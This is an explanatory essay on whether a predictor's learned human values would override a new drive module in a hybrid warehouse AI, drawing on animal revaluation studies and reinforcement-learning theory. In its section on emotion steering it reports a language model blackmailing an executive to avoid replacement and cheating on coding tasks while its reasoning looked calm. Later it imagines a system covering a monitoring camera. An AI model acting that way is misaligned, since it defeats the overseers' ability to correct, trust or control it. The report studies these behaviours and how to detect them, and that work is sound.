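Current during the second offer made the curve shallower, meaning the monkeys chose less consistently, but it didn't noticeably change the relative value of the juices. Current during the first offer didn't reduce consistency. The monkeys could compare the offers only once the second one had appeared, so Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disturbed the comparison. The current didn't slow the monkeys down or increase their errors, which makes a loss of motivation unlikely.

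Choices became less consistent at these very weak currents and at 125 microamps, but not at 25 or 50, which is one reason for caution. The team suggests that very weak currents mainly activate inhibitory cells, but hasn't tested this.

Their earlier experiments at 50 microamps come closer to the test for control. That current probably raised the firing of the cells that signal the value of each offer. The monkeys shifted towards whichever juice came in the wider range of amounts, even though the offers on the screen had not changed. Because these cells adjust to the range of values on offer, the same few extra spikes add more apparent value to the juice with the wider range.

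### Why the results differ

A difference between species can't be the whole explanation. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues silenced the OFC of 12 rats while they weighed up two cues for flavoured water. The rats became less likely to pick the larger reward. When only one cue appeared, silenced rats still responded faster to cues for larger rewards. They apparently still knew what each cue was worth but used that knowledge less well when they had to choose.

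Other experiments on rats found no such effect. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the medial OFC during a choice task and saw no change in the rats' choices. They had earlier found the same with the lateral OFC. Gore and colleagues suspect that rats in some of the earlier studies had encountered the same pairs of cues so often that they chose out of habit. Their own rats encountered the cues in pairs only during testing.

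There is also evidence from monkeys that the OFC has a role in learning. In *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior*, Oyama, Majima and colleagues (2024) taught two macaques that five pictures stood for one to five drops of juice, and then reversed the order. Silencing the OFC with a drug had no effect on performance before the reversal but impaired it afterwards. In the team's model of the behaviour, silencing lowered the monkeys' learning rate but did not change the randomness of their choices.

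The exact part of the OFC may also matter. In the preprint *Distinct contributions of anterior and posterior orbitofrontal cortex to outcome-guided behavior*, Liu, Porter and colleagues (2025) used magnetic pulses to disturb networks connected to the front or back of the OFC in 48 people. The participants learned which pictures predicted sweet or savoury food smells, and the next day they ate a meal that matched one of the smells. Disturbing the back network before the meal made them more likely to keep choosing pictures that predicted the smell of the food they had just eaten, even though they rated that smell as less pleasant, as people normally do after eating. Disturbing the front network had a similar effect only when done before the learning, although the evidence for a difference between the two networks was weaker at that stage.

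Miller and colleagues suggest that the OFC may help whenever an animal revises its plans, which could explain many of these findings. In their task, this revision happens between trials and looks like learning, while in a monkey comparing two juices, it happens after the offers appear and looks like choosing. The idea is plausible, but it still needs an experiment in which the same animals do both kinds of task.

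Until then, engineers who find a value signal in a recording will not know from that alone what the signal did in the brain. They would have to test its role in the predictor directly.

### Changing "desperation" in a language model

Such tests are easier in an artificial network because researchers can change its internal activity directly. The most relevant example is Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). The company's researchers asked their model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded the network's activity as it processed the stories. They extracted a typical pattern for each emotion, called an emotion vector. They could then *steer* the model by strengthening or weakening a vector without changing the prompt, which is the same kind of intervention as setting *h*.

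In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that another system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model used blackmail in 22 per cent of trials across a set of such scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72 per cent when the researchers steered the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and fell to 0 when they steered it the other way. Anthropic says the released version rarely uses blackmail.

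Steering also changed which activities the model preferred. When the researchers offered it pairs from a list of 64 activities, steering towards a positive emotion while it read about one activity made it more likely to pick that one. Stronger steering didn't always produce more of the same behaviour. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

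The "desperate" vector also rose when the model read the executive's desperate emails, and again when it was working out its own response. The network seems to use much the same pattern to represent another character's desperation and that of the character it is playing. If a brain predictor did this with hunger, engineers couldn't tell from an active hunger variable whether the system was about to look for food or had just noticed a hungry shopper.

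In another result relevant to silent override, strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more often on programming tasks it could not complete honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. The company's engineers therefore could not rely on a system's words to show that it was hungry.

The comparison is limited because Claude learned from text and these experiments changed emotions rather than bodily needs. Anthropic thinks the model probably represents other psychological and physiological states too, but the steering results do not show that hunger would have similar effects. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains. But the experiments show that a network can learn to represent a human state by learning to predict people, and that the representation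 can then control what the network does.

### Imitating a motive and having one

Goldenberg and Gross accept that the steering changed Claude's behaviour but deny that Claude has functional emotions. In a frightened person, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act, and these changes last as long as the episode does. They argue that nothing comparable happens in Claude, where the emotion vectors influence the next piece of text much as any other feature of the context would. In their view, Claude has learned to represent the concept of desperation, but its motivation doesn't change. They don't think functional emotions require a body or conscious feelings, and they would change their minds if a model's emotions produced lasting changes in how it processed information.

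The same objection applies to a rollout. A system that imitates a hungry person may not be hungry, just as an actor playing Macbeth doesn't want to be king. But the actor stops when the play ends, and his own wishes keep him from stabbing anyone. In a plain rollout, only the imitation chooses the actions. If the system imitates someone who leaves a shelf unstocked to go and buy chocolate, the shelf stays empty whether or not the system wanted the chocolate. For hunger to override a new drive, it is enough that the represented hunger controls the behaviour.

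Goldenberg and Gross's point about duration matters in practice, though. Anthropic found that Claude's emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text rather than a lasting mood. Hunger in a brain predictor might well last longer. In Allen's mice, the pattern of activity associated with thirst persisted from trial to trial until the animals had drunk enough, and a rollout feeds each moment's brain activity into the next. Engineers could measure this by briefly setting the hunger variable high, then letting it vary freely and timing how long the system kept looking for food. An effect that faded within seconds would hardly disrupt the warehouse work, but one that lasted until the system had simulated a meal could keep it away from the shelves for much of a shift.

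## How would learned human values combine with a new drive module?

How long an old want keeps influencing a hybrid depends partly on how engineers connect the predictor to the drive module. They could treat the learned human values as first guesses, as habits that persist unless the module's signal is stronger, or as an extra reward. They could also have the predictor suggest plans, or use it in place of the module when the module has no information of its own. Reinforcement-learning theory gives exact answers for simple versions of these designs, but only experiments can show whether animals and trained networks behave the same way. In the examples below, the warehouse system chooses between restocking an aisle and going to the vending machine, and the numbers are invented.

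### Human values as starting estimates

The engineers could copy the predictor's values into a new learner and let the drive module supply every reward from then on. After each trial, the learner moves its estimate for the chosen option part of the way towards the reward it received:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate *α* sets the size of the step. Suppose the recorded people loved going to the vending machine, so the estimate for that trip starts at 10. The module gives the trip only 2, for the occasional shelf the system tidies on the way. With *α* at 0.1, the estimate drops to 9.2 after one trip, and after *n* trips it is 2 + 8 × 0.9^*n*.

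Restocking earns 5, and we first assume the learner already estimates this correctly. A greedy learner, which always picks the option with the highest estimate, still prefers the machine after nine trips, when the machine's estimate is 5.10. After the tenth trip, that estimate falls to 4.79 and the learner switches to restocking.

Now suppose the recorded people saw no point in restocking, so the estimate for restocking starts at 0. The estimate for the machine falls towards 2 but never below it, so the greedy learner always chooses the machine and never finds out that restocking is worth 5. This continues even after the estimate for the machine has lost nearly all its inflation. By then the estimate almost perfectly matches the reward the learner gets there, so an engineer who checked only the prediction errors would think that training had finished.

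Exploration fixes this slowly. If the learner tries restocking on one trial in 20, it needs five tries to raise the estimate above 2, which takes about 100 trials. A quicker remedy is to start every unfamiliar option at 10 as well. The learner then tries both options and lowers its estimates of both, but it lowers the one for restocking less, so it settles on restocking. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) cites earlier results on tasks where a learner has to find a goal. If its starting estimates are too low, the time it needs can grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions. With optimistic estimates in a predictable environment, the time grows only polynomially, a much slower rate of growth.

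The company should therefore worry more about what the recorded people never thought worth doing than about what they loved. An overestimate of an option's value shrinks by half about every seven trials because the system keeps trying the option, but an underestimate can stay hidden for as long as the system avoids it. Engineers could expose an underestimate by making the system restock a few dozen times and checking whether its later choices change.

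This assumes that the learner stores each value separately and keeps learning. In a neural network, changing one estimate usually alters others, for better or worse. If the company freezes the weights when it installs the system, whatever remains of the human values will stay.

### The predictor as a prior policy

A different design keeps the predictor's action probabilities as a *prior policy*, the probabilities a system has before a new reward is taken into account. The module then shifts them according to the rule

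new probability of *a* ∝ *p*(*a*) × exp( *r*(*a*) / *β* )

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability the predictor gives to action *a*, *r*(*a*) is the module's reward for it, and *β* sets how closely the system stays to its prior. ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose people went to the vending machine 95 per cent of the time and restocked 5 per cent of the time, while the module assigns a value of 1 to restocking and 0 to the machine. With *β* at 1, the weights are 5 × 2.72 = 13.6 for restocking and 95 for the machine. The system therefore restocks only 12.5 per cent of the time, even though the module favours restocking. Lowering *β* strengthens the module's influence.

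| *β* | Chance of restocking | Reward advantage needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 2.94 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 1.47 |
| 0.25 | 74% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.29 |

The rule is the exact solution to a problem that engineers often set their systems, including many language models. They want as much reward as possible, but they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

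score = average reward − *β* × KL(new policy, prior policy)

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. If *Z* is the sum of *p*(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/*β*) over all actions, a little algebra turns the score for any policy *π* into

*β* log *Z* − *β* × KL(*π*, the policy given by the rule)

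The first term does not depend on *π*, so the score is highest when the second term is zero, which happens only when the system follows the rule. In the example with *β* at 1, a system that always restocked would receive a reward of 1 but a penalty of 3.0. The 12.5 per cent policy scores slightly above zero, so it is the better compromise by this standard.

Unlike an inflated starting estimate, the human preference here does not fade with experience. The system could know the module's rewards perfectly and still go to the machine most of the time, because the penalty always applies. The penalty also adds up over the steps of a plan. If a plan needs three steps in a row that people take 5 per cent of the time, its prior probability is about 1 in 8,000. The plan would need a reward advantage of about 9*β* to have an even chance against everything else the system might do. If the predictor gives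 an action zero probability, the system will never take it, whatever the reward.

Engineers can weaken the human preference by repeating the process with each new policy as the next prior. At *β* = 1, each round multiplies the odds of restocking by 2.72, so after three rounds the system restocks just over half the time.

The engineers can easily measure this compromise. If they set the module's rewards for the two actions equal, the system falls back to 95 against 5, and they can read the human preference directly from its choices. They can also vary the reward advantage and plot the log odds of restocking against it. The points should lie on a straight line with slope 1/*β*, and the human preference sets the line's height where the rewards are equal.

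### Human value as an extra reward

The engineers might instead add the human value of an outcome to the module's reward, perhaps hoping to make the system learn faster. Suppose the module gives restocking a reward of 5 and a trip to the machine a reward of 4. The human value of chocolate adds 2 to the trip, raising its total to 6, so a system that has learned both totals correctly goes to the machine. More training does not correct this and makes the system better at collecting chocolate.

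The bonus changes the final choice only if it is larger than restocking's lead. A bonus of 0.9 would leave restocking ahead, while a bonus of 1.1 would reverse the choice. A small error in the predictor's estimate of how much people like chocolate could therefore have no effect or change the choice entirely.

Extra rewards have misled learning systems even when no human wants were involved. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching a goal. The designer then adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. One move forward and one move back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can earn more by repeating them forever than by finishing. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998 with a simulated bicycle that they rewarded for riding towards its goal but did not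 penalise for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state *s* of the task a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*. A move from *s* to the next state *s*′ then earns an extra

*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

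where *γ* is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. Klassen gives the bicycle's successive positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. With no discounting, a move forward still earns 3 extra points, but a move back now loses 3. A loop adds nothing and costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer intervened.

For the general proof, let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the system can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. Adding *F* changes this to *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*), because the potentials of all the later states cancel out. Φ(*s*) is the same for every action available in *s*, so the best action doesn't change. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the rewards, can make a worse policy look best in some task, so a designer would need to know more about the task to rule this out.

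Chocolate can also be given a potential. Suppose the potential is 2 while the system holds a bar and 0 at the start and end of the trip. The system gains 2 when it buys the bar and loses 2 when it finishes it, so the trip is worth 4 + 2 − 2 = 4, less than the 5 for restocking. The raw bonus was different because the system kept the 2 points.

But for the theorem to apply, the engineers would have to count hunger as part of the state and give the hungry and full states their own potentials. Otherwise, if they treated the bar as worth 2 when a hungry system bought it but only 0.5 when the same system finished it and was full, 1.5 points would be left over. The trip would then be worth 5.5, and the machine would again be the higher-valued choice.

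### What shaping has in common with starting estimates

Adding a potential-based bonus, usually called *shaping*, is closely related to changing the starting estimates. Wiewiora compared two learners that use Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of *Q* for every action in every state. One learner receives the shaping bonus, while the other receives no bonus but starts with its estimates for each state higher by that state's potential. Given the same experiences, both change their estimates by the same amounts.

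One move of Klassen's bicycle shows why. The move goes from a position with potential 3 to one with potential 6 and has a reward of −1. The shaped learner, whose estimates all start at 0, gets −1 + 3 = 2, which is 2 more than its estimate. The other learner's estimate for the old position was 3. It gets −1 and reaches a position it estimates at 6, for a total of 5, which is also 2 more than its estimate. If the two learners choose actions by the differences between their estimates, as nearly all learners do, they will also have the same chance of taking each action next.

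The theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state alone, which add the same amount to every action. Starting the machine at 10 and restocking at 0 favours one action over the other, so the theorem does not cover that case. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) adds that the two methods match only under unrealistically strict conditions, because real learners do not receive a fixed sequence of experiences. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that even a perfect potential, equal to the true value of every state, helps a learner recognise good actions only if the learner's starting estimates suit the bonus.

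A potential built from human values would therefore influence the system only while it learned, provided the system explored enough. The company might not choose this option, however. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, reports that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses without the guarantee.

To detect a raw human bonus, the engineers need to record the module's reward separately from the total. When the system starts going to the machine, the total rises from 5 to 6, which looks like progress, but the module's own part falls from 5 to 4.

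### The predictor proposes and the module ranks

The company could have the module make every final decision. The predictor would generate a list of plans, each a short rollout, and the module would pick the one with the highest reward. Human values would not affect the ranking, but human habits would still determine which plans are on the list.

Suppose the best plan is to restock the aisles in reverse order, and the predictor proposes it 2 per cent of the time because people rarely work that way. If the predictor makes 20 independent suggestions, the chance that the plan appears at least once is

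1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33

Two times out of three, the suggestions don't include the plan the module would rate highest. The module would need 149 suggestions for a 95 per cent chance of getting that plan, and about 3,000 for a plan that people follow once in a thousand times.

Hunger could still have an effect. If the predictor simulates a hungry person who is impatient to finish, the share of suggestions containing the reverse-order plan might fall from 2 to 0.5 per cent. The plan's chance of reaching the list would then drop from 33 to under 10 per cent, even though the module would rank suggestions as before.

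The predictor can also affect the ranking if the module uses it to forecast what each plan will achieve. If the recorded people tended to give up halfway through a long aisle because they were bored, the predictor may forecast that the system will give up too. The module would then rank the plan lower, even though a machine without boredom could have finished it.

The module's records would show none of this. The system always carries out the plan the module scores highest, so the module appears in them to be in complete control. The engineers would have to add plans from another source, such as a search program or a warehouse manager, and count how often the module scores them above the predictor's best plan. To check the forecasts, they could carry out some low-ranked plans and compare the results with the predictions.

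Whether the human influence fades depends on whether the engineers retrain the predictor on the chosen plans. If the predictor stays fixed, the reverse-order plan will keep appearing in a third of the lists. If they retrain it and the reverse-order plan wins whenever it appears, that plan will make up 33 per cent of the new training examples. If the predictor learns that proportion, the plan will almost certainly appear in the next list of 20. This retraining cannot teach the predictor a plan that never reached the module.

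### Deferring and overriding

In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, a post revised in 2024, Byrnes proposes that the brain switches between a learned value and a built-in drive to set *valence*, meaning how good or bad the person's current action or thought is. He divides the brain into a part that learns during life, including the cortex and striatum, and a *steering subsystem* in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which evolution has mostly fixed in advance. The striatum learns to predict valence. The steering subsystem then either uses that prediction as the actual valence or overrides it with what Byrnes calls ground truth, such as pain or the taste of food.

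His example is a man who feels cold and goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. During the 30 seconds this takes, the brainstem has no direct evidence that the plan is good, so it relies on the learned prediction that it is, and he keeps climbing. When he puts the sweater on, the brainstem senses the warmth and overrides the prediction with that real signal.

When the steering subsystem defers to the guess and the situation stays much the same, the guess is compared with itself, so the error is zero and nothing changes. An override can produce an error, which moves the guess towards the new value. Byrnes illustrates this with the psychiatrist David Burns, who as a schoolboy stood at the top of a ladder until his fear of heights disappeared. On Byrnes's reading, the learned prediction kept producing fear for about 15 minutes. Then the brainstem stopped the reaction because nothing was happening,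 and that correction permanently changed the prediction.

A hybrid built on this plan would replace the steering subsystem with the drive module. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says that programmers of a brain-like AI would have a "reward function slot" in their code that they could fill with whatever they liked. But he thinks the cortex starts life with very little learned content, whereas the warehouse company's predictor would already contain many guesses about what is good.

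Suppose the predictor assigns a value of 10 to a trip to the vending machine, while the module would assign it 2 if it evaluated the trip. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten overrides would bring the predictor's value below 5, just as ten rewards did for the greedy learner. But if the module evaluated only one trip in 50, those ten overrides would take 500 trips. On the other trips, the module would defer to the predictor and output the value learned from humans. An engineer who saw an output of 10 would wrongly conclude that the module's own drive favored chocolate.

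The worst case is an outcome that the module cannot evaluate. If it can count shelves but cannot detect friendly conversation, it may never override the predictor's guess that chatting to colleagues is worthwhile. Byrnes contrasts this with textbook reinforcement learning, in which a learner adds up all its future rewards. A textbook learner treats no signal from the module as a reward of zero. If its estimate for a chat starts at 10, ten unrewarded chats reduce the estimate to 3.5. In a system that defers to the predictor when the module gives no signal, the estimate stays at 10.

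Byrnes thinks the brain works more like the deferring system than the textbook one. He notes that people do not remember a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20. But he says he has no conclusive proof, that he worked through the circuit in his head instead of simulating it, and that the brain may take a weighted average of the guess and the ground truth. In a hybrid, weighting the two equally would correct the guess half as fast as a full override.

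The engineers might try to skip the slow process by writing a high value for full shelves straight into the predictor. Byrnes imagines a similar step in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI*, in which somebody makes the concept of the moon feel very good to an adult. The person would still have their old values, but Byrnes expects their plans and goals to shift towards the moon eventually if its new valence is high enough compared with that of justice, friendship, eating and everything else they already value.

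Frequent overrides would remove more of the human values, but in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes warns that continued learning can fit a system's motives to its reward function so closely that the system exploits the function's mistakes. For example, a warehouse system that had lost all interest in chocolate might learn to cover the camera that checks for empty shelves.

The most useful thing to log in this design is when the module defers to the predictor and when it overrides it. The engineers could then calculate what share of the system's choices rested on the predictor's guess alone. They could also pick some of those choices at random, have the module or a human inspector evaluate them properly, and see how many would have been different.

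### Open conflict and silent override

These examples let us define more exactly the two ways human wants could interfere with a new drive. In both, the module and the residual motivation favour different actions. In an *open conflict*, the records engineers ordinarily keep show the disagreement, because the system earns less of the module's reward than it could or wavers between the two actions. In a *silent override*, the residual motivation determines the action, but those records show no such sign.

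Telling them apart takes two checks. The engineers first neutralise the human contribution and see whether the system switches to the action the module would choose with full information. Depending on the design, they could raise the low starting estimates, make the prior probabilities equal, remove the bonus, bring in outside plans or make the module evaluate every option. If the action does not change, the system may have made a mistake, such as misjudging how many boxes were in the stockroom. If it does change, the engineers search the earlier records for any sign of the disagreement.

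A strong prior policy produces an open conflict, since the system does not choose the module's preferred option seven times out of eight and so earns little module reward. The override is silent when a greedy learner never tries restocking, or when the module ranks a list that lacks its preferred option. A deferring module is an even clearer case of silent override, because its output copies the human value.

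The same behaviour can count as a silent override or an open conflict, depending on what the company records. A raw bonus for chocolate is a silent override if the engineers see only the total reward of 6, and an open conflict if they see that the module supplied 4 of it when another choice would have earned 5 from the module. The engineers would also have to run the checks with simulated hunger set both high and low, because a system that restocks perfectly when hunger is low could still override the module when hunger is high.

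## Do old values give way when the drive changes?

A hybrid's old preferences could disappear at once, fade over many trips or never fade, depending on how the predictor stores them. Psychologists call a change in the value of a familiar outcome *revaluation*, and for decades they have used it to find out which of an animal's actions change to match the new value and which continue as before. Researchers have run comparable tests on language models by training them towards one set of preferences and then another.

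### A salt lever that rats had learned to avoid

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught 12 rats to dislike a metal lever. Each time the lever came out of the wall and a sound played, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever came with sugar water and a third with nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes stayed against the opposite wall.

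The researchers then gave the rats injections that imitate a lack of sodium, a need these rats had never felt. The next day the salt lever came out without any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot before the lever came out. The rats were as interested in the sugar lever as before and still showed almost no interest in the third.

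The rats had done all this when the salt had only ever tasted disgusting to them. When they tasted it again later that day, they mostly responded with the tongue movements that rats make to sugar, but this did not make the lever more attractive. Once they had recovered from the shortage, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats worked out the lever's value on the spot, from a memory of the taste and the present state of their bodies. They use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which in simplified form is

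pull of the cue = *r* + log *κ* + *γV*

Here *r* is the value learned in the past, *κ* represents the current state of the body and brain, and *γV* is the discounted value of whatever comes next. Suppose *r* is −2 and nothing comes next. In the usual state *κ* is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the pull stays at −2. If a lack of sodium raises *κ* to 20, the logarithm adds 3 and the pull becomes +1. The increase has to apply only to salt cues, or the same 3 points would have made the third lever attractive too.

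Recordings of these rats during training would have given a predictor very little information about the later change. In a separate group of rats, the team measured Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons after they have been active. The salt lever and the need together raised Fos levels by 1,700 per cent in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum. The need alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions. A predictor trained on the first 50 pairings would have had no examples of the need or this response, and all its examples would have led it to predict retreat. To forecast the approach, it would need to represent the taste of salt separately from its unpleasantness, and also model how a lack of sodium affects that taste.

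The rats may have been born with some of that knowledge. Wild animals often run short of sodium, and hormones that signal the shortage act on particular brain circuits. The need was new to each rat, but its ancestors had faced it, which would not be true of a need for full shelves.

### Rats that keep working for food they no longer want

Robinson and Berridge also mention experiments with the opposite result. Rats that needed salt for the first time did not choose actions that had earned them salt in the past until they had tasted it again while they needed it. Until then, they seem to have relied on the value they remembered salt having.

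Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues developed a standard test for this kind of failure. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets and then paired the pellets with illness. In an *outcome devaluation* test, the experimenter then returns the lever but withholds the food. An animal that thinks of the food should press less. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes the classic finding that rats press less for devalued food after moderate training but press as before after extended training. Adams found this first, and others repeated it.

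The same work simulates the test with a pellet worth 1 before the poison and −1 after it. If every press earns a pellet, a planner calculates

value of pressing = P(pellet | press) × value of pellet = 1 × (−1) = −1

and stops. A learner with a cached value still has 1 stored against the lever, and presses. Withholding the pellets matters because a rat that received them would soon learn from the bad taste, and the experimenter could no longer tell the planner from the other learner.

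The effect of long training is less regular than the classic account implies. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi et al. (2017) trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, then let them eat their fill of the food they had worked for. Only the 8-day group pressed less. The 16-day result fits the classic account, but the 2-day result suggests that rats can also start out pressing regardless of the food's current value. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, where the lever's arrival signalled each trial, 13 rats responded to devaluation after one session but lost that sensitivity within six.

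Other rats stayed flexible for far longer. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats pressed less for alcohol if they had just drunk some, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. Individual rats changed in different directions between those two points, so more training didn't reliably produce a habit.

Even within one animal, some actions can follow a reward's new value while others don't. After long training, the mice in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* pressed the lever as though the reward had kept its value. But they licked less and checked the food tray less, as expected if they knew the reward had lost value. An engineer who tested a hybrid on only one kind of behaviour could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the rest. For example, the system might stop recommending chocolate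 in its written reports but still turn towards the vending machine.

### Pecking that costs a pigeon its food

The most stubborn example comes from an earlier experiment by Brown and Jenkins, in which a small light came on behind a key and pigeons then received grain whatever they did. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the lit key at some point in 160 trials, even though they gained nothing by it. Most of them first pecked it between trials 20 and 40.

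In 1969, Williams and Williams ran a version of the experiment, called *negative automaintenance*, in which a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014), most of the birds pecked less than before but kept pecking, and lost a significant amount of food. Later experiments found similar behaviour in rats and rabbits. Sanabria and colleagues saw much less of it in pigeons, using a slightly different procedure.

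In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared two kinds of trial in the same pigeons. Pecking a red key cancelled the food, while pecking a white key had no effect on it. The cancellation affected the pigeons' pecking but did not eliminate it. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), the same researchers separated pecks by duration and found that only the long pecks changed with their consequences. They proposed that the short pecks come from the bird's normal way of feeding.

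*Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons* (1973) compares how pigeons responded to two key colours, one signalling food and the other an electric shock. A peck would have cancelled either. The pigeons pecked on the food trials and not on the shock trials, so they lost the food and received the shocks. If they had chosen by consequences, they would have done the reverse.

Lesaint and colleagues explain the pecking with two learning systems whose verdicts the brain adds together. One plans ahead and knows that pecking loses the food. The other gives each object a value and favours actions directed at valuable objects, so it favours pecking the light. Refraining earns no such bonus. If *ω* is the weight of the second system, the score for pecking is

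score = (1 − *ω*) × planner's score + *ω* × value of the light

Suppose the planner scores pecking at −1 and refraining at 0, and the light has a value of 0.6. With *ω* at 0.9, pecking scores −0.1 + 0.54 = 0.44, which beats refraining. With *ω* at 0.2, it scores −0.68, and the bird is more likely to hold back. A mixture of birds with high and low *ω* could explain the conflicting results. The light also keeps its value because food follows it each time the bird holds back.

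The pigeons' drive for food stayed the same throughout these experiments, and only the effect of pecking changed. The closest match in a hybrid is a drive module that keeps withholding reward from an action that the predictor still favours. Pigeons that couldn't stop pecking shifted their pecks to a second, harmless key if one was available, so a persistent tendency need not do damage.

### Which wants would change quickly in a hybrid

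The salt lever changed value at once because the rats combined what it predicted with what they now needed. Well-practised lever pressing can be slower to change because it relies on a stored value or on no value at all, and the pigeons' short pecks seem to be part of how they feed. But the kind of cue alone doesn't determine whether an animal's behaviour changes at once. Sign-trackers are rats that approach a lever that signals food, while goal-trackers go to the place where the food arrives. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* cites reports that sign-trackers do not adjust when they are full, and finds that goal-trackers do, even after extended training. Yet in Robinson and Berridge's experiment, both kinds of rat approached the salt lever straight away. A new need may change a cue's value more easily than a full stomach does, though the two experiments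 also differed in other ways.

Suppose the warehouse company's module gives chocolate a negative value. If the predictor calculates values from outcomes, and the engineers have connected the module to that calculation, the system's first choice should change before any retraining. A cached value would fall gradually over a series of bad trips. A habit of pressing the chocolate button might persist even after those trips if it contributes separately to the choice, as it does in Lesaint's model.

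The company can't tell from the animal evidence which of these its predictor has learned. A rat's hundred sessions take a hundred days, whereas a network may process the same recording many times in an afternoon, and nobody knows whether that makes the network's values more like habits. The data would also contain the woman's own habits, however briefly the network trained on them. And a rat never stops learning, so even one that keeps acting on old values may eventually adjust, but a predictor with frozen weights can adjust only if it can recalculate.

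### Reward models that keep their base model's values

Trained networks offer a more direct test of how preferences survive new training. A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's answers according to what people are likely to prefer. Developers usually make one by further training an existing language model, the *base model*, on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Much like the drive module, a reward model rates how good an outcome is.

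Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They posed 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word in its vocabulary. Llama-based models ranked words about personal achievement and freedom higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about love and relationships lower. The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, the top ten words for a Gemma-based model included five about relationships and none about achievement, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement.

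The team traced the difference to the base models by running the rule for prior policies backwards. If a reward turns one set of probabilities into another, the reward for each word equals, up to a constant, a multiple of

log( new probability / old probability )

Researchers treated Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, and gave little weight to words that neither would use. In all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, the implied reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap mostly grew with model size.

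Then they trained their own reward models from both bases, Llama and Gemma, with identical settings and data. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four snapshots. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. They also trained on a different data set in four sizes, from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 pairs overcame most of it.

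Further training removed an inherited preference in that case, but not in every case. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Another group's models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training included a term that protects the base model's language ability and may have protected its preferences too.

None of this training targeted love or freedom. The people who compared answers were judging ordinary replies, so the data may have put little pressure on this preference. A module that penalized every trip to the vending machine would apply much more pressure. The measurements also concern words, mostly one at a time, and a ranking of words differs from a drive that makes a machine cross a warehouse.

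The result suggests that the drive module may also bring in human preferences if the company builds it by retraining a language model to judge whether a warehouse is in good order. Even if the engineers removed every trace of appetite from the predictor, the system could still slightly favour friendly conversation over keeping the shelves full.

### Language models that slide back

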